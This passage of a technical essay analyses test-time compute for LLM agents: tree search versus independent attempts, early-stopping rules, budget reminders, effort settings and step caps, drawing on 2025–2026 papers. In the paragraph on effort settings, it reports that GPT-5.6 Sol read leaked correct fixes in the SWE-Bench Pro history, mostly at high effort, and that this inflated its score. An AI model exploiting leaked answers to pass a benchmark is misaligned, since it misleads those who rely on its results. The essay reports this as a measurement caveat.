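In the earlier ten-step task, the model gets each step right 80% of the time and the program can recognise a correct final result. With a budget of 100 steps, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 68% of the time. A tree search could instead generate ten first halves, have a checker judge them, and generate ten second halves from those the checker accepts. A 70% accurate checker accepts 70% of correct halves and 30% of wrong ones.

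| Checker of the first halves | All ten continuations from one accepted half | Continuations spread over all accepted halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 68% |
| 70% accurate | 52% | 79% |
| 90% accurate | 79% | 92% |
| Perfect | 96% | 96% |

*Chance of success with 100 steps, not counting the cost of the checks*

Without a checker, the tree can at best match independent attempts. If it commits to one branch, it needs a checker that is just over 80% accurate to beat them, which is close to the threshold in Chen, White and colleagues' experiments. If it keeps several branches, a much weaker checker is enough.

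*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) limits each method to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 generated tokens per problem and uses a reward model to choose the final answer. The paper's own method, BG-MCTS, explores less and favours deeper nodes as the budget runs out. The table gives average accuracy over the three budgets, on the hardest MATH500 problems and on AIME.

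| Benchmark and model | One answer, refined repeatedly | Independent attempts | Standard tree search | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| MATH500, Qwen3-32B | 74.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
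| AIME, Qwen3-32B | 22.8% | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Independent attempts beat standard tree search in five of the six rows. BG-MCTS beat independent attempts in all six, by only 0.7 to 3.9 points. AB-MCTS, the adaptive method, also did worse than independent attempts in most of the mathematics tests. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that AB-MCTS needs richer feedback and larger budgets.

The budgets cover only output tokens, which favours tree search. In tree search, the model re-reads the path at every step and the reward model scores each new node, while an independent attempt needs only one reading of the question and one score at the end. If the budgets also counted input tokens and reward-model calls, BG-MCTS's small lead could disappear.

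On a set of physics problems, standard tree search did much better than independent attempts, at 23.7% against 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 32.6% against 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. But the program scored each unfinished solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the correct answer, and the budget did not include these completions. These results therefore show how useful a good checker is, but they don't show how well tree search would work for a user without the answers.

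Refining one answer repeatedly performed worst of these methods, but this is weak evidence about how it would perform with models trained to reason at length. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it used too much of the budget.

One long chain can also cost more than a tree. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026), agents worked to improve a question-answering workflow over 20 rounds. Always extending the same chain cost $36.70 and scored 89.3 out of 100. A tree that created extra branches only from the better nodes cost $15.26 and scored 91.0. The chain cost more because its context grew with every round. The difference in scores is within the variation between runs, so the saving is the more reliable result.

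Tree search can look better than single attempts when it uses more tokens, as Yu and colleagues' tests show. On 100 optimisation problems, three iterations of the full search found at least one correct solution for 82%, compared with 78% for three single attempts. But the search used 64,584 tokens per problem and the three attempts used 13,788, so the search's tokens would have been enough for 14 attempts.

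On 50 hard problems about allocating power in wireless networks, the full search found the optimum in 66%, while a single chain of reasoning found it in 4%. The search used 36 times as many tokens. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 36 would succeed 77% of the time. The real rate would probably be lower, because models often made the same mistake, writing one constraint in a form that the solver rejects. A search over different plans is more likely to avoid such an error, although here too the scorer had the correct answers.

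A flawed scorer can also make a search look better than it is. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examines a related method, in which a model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. On one task, rerunning the candidate programs removed both a fivefold headline gain and the ranking of methods.

Independent attempts are therefore the better default for short answers and for tasks where the program can check only the finished result, and they are easy to run in parallel. Tree search is more likely to be worth the computation when tests can catch errors partway through, especially if the earlier steps took a lot of computation or fresh attempts keep repeating the same mistake. Debugging a long program with good tests has these features, which school mathematics problems usually lack.

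## Stopping early and setting budgets

A retry loop, a debate or a tree search can continue long after the gains stop justifying the computation. To stop at the right moment, the system has to estimate what the next round would achieve before running it.

### When another round is worth its cost

The rule is to continue while

expected gain in the chance of success × value of success > cost of the next round

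In this invented example, a correct solution is worth $10, each round costs 50 cents, and a reliable test shows whether a round has succeeded. The chances in the table apply only if all earlier rounds have failed.

| Round | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $1.67 |
| 2 | 10% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| 3 | 3% | $0.30 | $0.50 | $16.67 |

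The agent should stop after two rounds, when it has solved 37% of such tasks at an average cost of 85 cents. Allowing a third round would solve another 1.9 percentage points, which is worth 19 cents per task but would cost 32 cents.

A round breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of success, which is 5% here. If the solution were worth $20, the third round would be worth running at 50 cents, but not if re-reading the earlier rounds raised its cost to 70 cents.

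This rule accounts for only the next round, so it works when each round is less promising than the last. If a fourth round had a 30% chance of success, the agent should run the third round to reach it.

### Why agents misjudge the next round

The falling success rates in the example could come entirely from differences between tasks. If the agent has a 77% chance of success per round on 39% of the tasks and no chance on the rest, the overall success rates for the three rounds are 30%, 10% and about 3%. After two failures, about 97% of the remaining tasks are impossible. Valuing a third round as if the task were solvable would give $7.70, but the round is worth less than 30 cents on average.

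An agent that could recognise and skip the impossible tasks would solve all the others with an average of 0.5 rounds per task, including the skipped ones. The agent that stops after two rounds uses an average of 1.7 and solves slightly fewer tasks.

Agents predict their own token use poorly, and they seem no better at judging how much effort a task needs. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), models read a task and chose how much reasoning to use on it. They did not consistently do better than a random choice.

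Agents can also stop too soon. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent usually stopped because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck.

### Stopping when answers agree or stop changing

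A debate with a fixed number of rounds continues even if the agents agree immediately. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Aegean that ends it earlier. With three agents, the debate stops once at least two of them agree and their answer has stayed the same for two rounds in a row. The program then cancels any agent that is still writing. The comparison system waits for every agent in every round and takes a majority vote at the end.

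| Problems | Output tokens, comparison system | Output tokens, Aegean | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5,700 | 1,300 | 4.4 times |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 10,700 | 3,300 | 3.3 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 59,900 | 46,000 | 1.3 times |
| IMO (olympiad mathematics) | 73,800 | 64,800 | 1.1 times |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. On GSM8K, stopping at the first agreement gave 85% accuracy, while waiting for the answer to hold for a second round gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy.

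Ruan and colleagues' proof that the answers never get worse from round to round assumes that an agent that reads several solutions does at least as well as the best of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, in which agents often abandoned right answers, contradict this assumption. So does one of Ruan and colleagues' own tests, in which Llama 3.1 8B solved only 54% of the AIME problems after reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which solved 70%. Agreement on a wrong answer also ends the debate early and makes it look as if it needs little computation.

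A loop that repeatedly revises one answer can stop when the text hardly changes between drafts. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) had one agent write answers to 60 HotpotQA questions and another criticise them, for six rounds. Shrivastava then applied every stopping rule to the same stored drafts, so random variation in the writing could not explain differences between the rules. The "little change" rule converts each draft to a list of numbers representing its meaning, and stops the loop when those numbers change very little twice in a row.

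| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Little change between drafts | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| The same, plus a quality check every round | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Best round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

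The quality check more than halved the number of rounds but more than doubled the tokens used, so any estimate of what a stopping rule saves has to include the tokens used by its checks. These figures imply that a model used about 9,000 tokens to judge each draft, while a round of writing and criticism took under 2,000.

A fixed limit of three rounds saved more tokens than the rule based on changes in meaning, at the same quality. Stopping after the first draft scored highest among the practical rules, though its lead could be due to chance. HotpotQA answers are short, so revision may have had little to improve. The last row suggests that a better draft often exists, but it overstates the possible gain because the highest of several noisy scores is often high by chance.

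### Spending more where the agent is unsure

Disagreement among sampled actions can also show where extra computation would help. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) present CATTS, a method for agents that operate websites. At each step, CATTS samples five possible actions and groups those that mean the same thing. If the samples clearly favour one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, another model call compares the options and chooses one.

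Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the tokens per task.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One action sampled per step | 38.8%, 96,000 | 22.6%, 169,000 |
| Five, majority vote | 42.4%, 460,000 | 20.2%, 888,000 |
| Twenty, majority vote | 43.0%, 1.8 million | 15.1%, 3.6 million |
| Five, extra call at every step | 42.8%, 442,000 | 27.4%, 960,000 |
| CATTS, best setting | 47.9%, 405,000 | 32.0%, 922,000 |

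The extra call helped when the votes were split but hurt when they agreed, because it sometimes overruled a good action. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of tasks in which the call overruled a strong majority at least once, compared with 46.9% of the other tasks.

CATTS used only 4–8% fewer tokens than making the extra call at every step, because it still samples five actions to check whether they disagree. On WebArena-Lite, the simple agent that samples one action used about 250,000 tokens per completed task, while CATTS used about 3.4 million extra tokens for each additional task completed. Caching would narrow the difference in dollar cost. The 47.9% is also slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold for a split vote from results on the same tasks. The average over all thresholds was 45.6%.

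A model can itself decide whether to continue. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), an orchestrating model requests one independent attempt at a time, reads it, and either requests another or writes the final answer. Its instructions require the expected information from each attempt to justify the computation used. This is a version of the marginal rule, which the paper traces to earlier research on the value of computation, but the model judges the gain informally, without any calculation.

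The table compares this with a system that always makes eight attempts. ATLAS-MM also lets the orchestrator choose which model makes each attempt. Each cell gives accuracy and cost per question.

| Benchmark | Always eight attempts | ATLAS | ATLAS-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.2%, $0.97 | 85.9%, $0.35 | 88.4%, $0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.1%, $1.51 | 82.3%, $0.53 | 85.6%, $0.69 |
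| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 58.0%, $3.71 | 56.0%, $1.59 | 60.0%, $1.54 |
| BabyVision (images) | 23.2%, $0.56 | 23.7%, $0.27 | 24.0%, $0.43 |

ATLAS cut costs by 52–65%. Its large accuracy gain on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence about early stopping, because the eight-attempt system did worse than a single attempt, at 83.3%. In another analysis of GPQA Diamond, 89% of runs stopped exactly when a correct majority first appeared. The 89% excludes runs in which no correct majority formed, where knowing when to stop matters most.

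### Telling agents their budget

Liu and colleagues tried a simpler change, having the program tell the agent after each tool result how many calls it has used and how many remain. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, this agent answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions at 6.8 cents each. Without the reminder, it needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents each.

The reminder does not always reduce cost. At the same limit of 10, the ordinary agent cost only 5.2 cents and reached 10.3% accuracy. With the reminder, the agent used more of a small budget, and the extra calls improved accuracy.

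A fuller system, BATS, also plans its search and checks each proposed answer. It then continues, changes direction or starts again, depending on the result of the check and the remaining budget. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 18.7% of the questions correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and 24.6% when it used the rest of its budget for new attempts. Stopping early would have lost almost a quarter of the right answers.

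### Effort settings and cheaper models

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun and colleagues varied it for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and input tokens accounted for almost half of the added cost.

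Turning reasoning off can also increase cost. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4.

Agents usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but benchmarks can exaggerate the gain. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the correct fixes in each project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read them on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77% to 59%.

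Because models are bad at choosing effort in advance, Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest effort level and retrying at the highest only after a failed correctness check. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving was 42% on GPQA Diamond, 25% on AIME and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, this approach cost more for four of the eight models. It always succeeded at least as often as the highest level alone, but it had the advantage of a second attempt and a reliable correctness check.

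Waiting time can matter more than the bill. On Terminal-Bench, this method cut the bill by 4.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra. When the user's time was added at $33.54 an hour, it cut the total cost by 19.5%.

The same approach works with a cheaper model. If an expensive attempt costs 1 and a cheap one costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, trying the cheap one first costs *c* + 1 − *p* on average. This saves money if *p* is greater than *c* and a test catches the failures. To save money, a model at a tenth of the price has to solve more than 10% of the tasks, and a low-effort attempt at 40% of the price has to solve more than 40%.

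Switching models mid-run is less attractive, because one model can't use another's KV cache. Passing a 100,000-token context to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 80 cents uncached, compared with 2 cents cached. Giving a cheaper model an easy subtask in its own short context avoids having to pass it the long one.

Choosing between models doesn't guarantee a lower cost. ATLAS-MM was more accurate than ATLAS on all four benchmarks but more expensive on three. Using a small model as the orchestrator didn't save money either. With Claude Sonnet making the attempts on the expert questions, Qin and colleagues paid $1.83 per question when Claude Haiku was the orchestrator and $1.50 when Claude Opus was.

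### Clearer tasks and trial runs

Some of an agent's cost comes from working out what the user wants. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model Kimi K3 tried to fix five software bugs over 2,700 runs, using descriptions with different amounts of detail. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user needed raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one bug, with no clear effect on the success rate.

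Concrete examples of correct behaviour helped more than general statements of success. Removing the examples increased the number of steps by 20% at low effort but only 2% at maximum effort, where the model reasoned at length anyway. At low effort, the raw output of the failing tests was the description that led to the least computation for four of the five bugs.

The saving may still not justify the time spent writing a longer specification. The runs cost about 12 cents on average at low effort and 56 cents at maximum, so a 30% saving is worth between 4 and 17 cents. At $120 an hour, that pays for at most five seconds of an engineer's time. Better specifications save a worthwhile amount only on much larger tasks, or when many runs use the same specification.

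A trial run is a better basis for a budget than the agent's own estimate. Smékal used four bugs to learn how cost varied with the description and effort level, then ran the agent once on the fifth, which cost 11 cents. This predicted the cost of the other settings with a median error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget of 1.9 times the prediction covered the average cost in 90% of settings. Individual runs vary, so some would still exceed the budget.

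### Savings on easy and hard tasks

Stopping early usually saves a larger share of the computation on easy tasks. Aegean saved 77% of the output tokens on school mathematics and 12% on olympiad problems. ATLAS saved about 65% on the two benchmarks where it was over 80% accurate, and 52–57% on the two harder ones. If a debate has a limit of five rounds, the system can skip 60% of them when the agents agree after two, but only 20% when they need four.

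Harder tasks often have larger absolute savings, even though their percentage savings are smaller. Aegean saved about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem and 4,400 per GSM8K problem. ATLAS saved $2.12 per question on HLE-Verified, where it was 56% accurate, and $0.62 on GPQA Diamond, where it was 86% accurate.

Time savings aren't always larger on easier problems either. With local models under heavy load, Aegean cut the average time by a factor of 1.9 to 4.1 on GSM8K and 2.9 to 20 on the harder AIME problems, depending on how many rounds the comparison system allowed. Slow agents and growing queues delayed the comparison system most on AIME. With commercial models, the savings were larger on GSM8K, at a factor of 6.2, than on AIME and the olympiad problems, both at 2.7.

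Every round spent on a task the agent can't solve is wasted, so stopping early could in principle save more on these tasks than on easy ones, if the system could recognise them. Rules that wait for agreement or a passed test can't make this saving, because the agreement or pass may never happen.

### What a hard cap gives up

A limit on the number of steps stops impossible tasks, but it also stops the few that need a long run. *RELAGENT* (Huang, Tichelman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from continuing. Its agent writes database queries to build a predictive model, then tests and revises it, for up to 60 turns. The agent often made a large part of its total gain on classification tasks in the first 5 to 10 turns, but progressed more slowly on tasks that involved predicting a number.

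One group of classification tasks was scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Average test scores were 77.8 with a limit of 10 turns, 77.5 with 20, 78.9 with 30 and 78.4 with 60. If the context grew as in the earlier worked example, with cache reads at a tenth of the input price, the input for 60 turns would cost about 14 times as much as for 10, for a gain of 0.6 points.

Individual runs can look quite different. In one, the agent's validation score reached 78.2 within the first seven turns, and further changes to the data lowered it. The agent then tried different kinds of predictive model, one of which raised the score to 89.9. A rule that ended the run after a few turns without progress could have prevented this improvement.

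Huang and colleagues also set the agent a puzzle that required finding an exact pattern in a network. In the hardest version, one of three runs found the pattern, on its 14th trial, and the other two failed to find it in the 30 trials allowed. A limit of ten trials would have saved a lot of computation, but it would also have stopped the successful run before it found the pattern.

Such losses are easy to overlook because a cap lowers the average cost. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks need 10 steps and the other 10 need 100, with the same context growth and prices as before. A limit of 30 steps cuts total input costs by 69% and loses 10% of the solutions. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, each lost solution would have cost another $10.60 in input. The cap is therefore a mistake if a solution is worth much more than that. If only one in five of the runs that reached step 30 would eventually succeed, each extra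 solution would cost about $53.

Pausing a run when it reaches its cap loses less than discarding it. The user can inspect the progress and decide whether to pay for more. Even if the cache has expired by then, rereading the 63,000-token context would cost only 63 cents.
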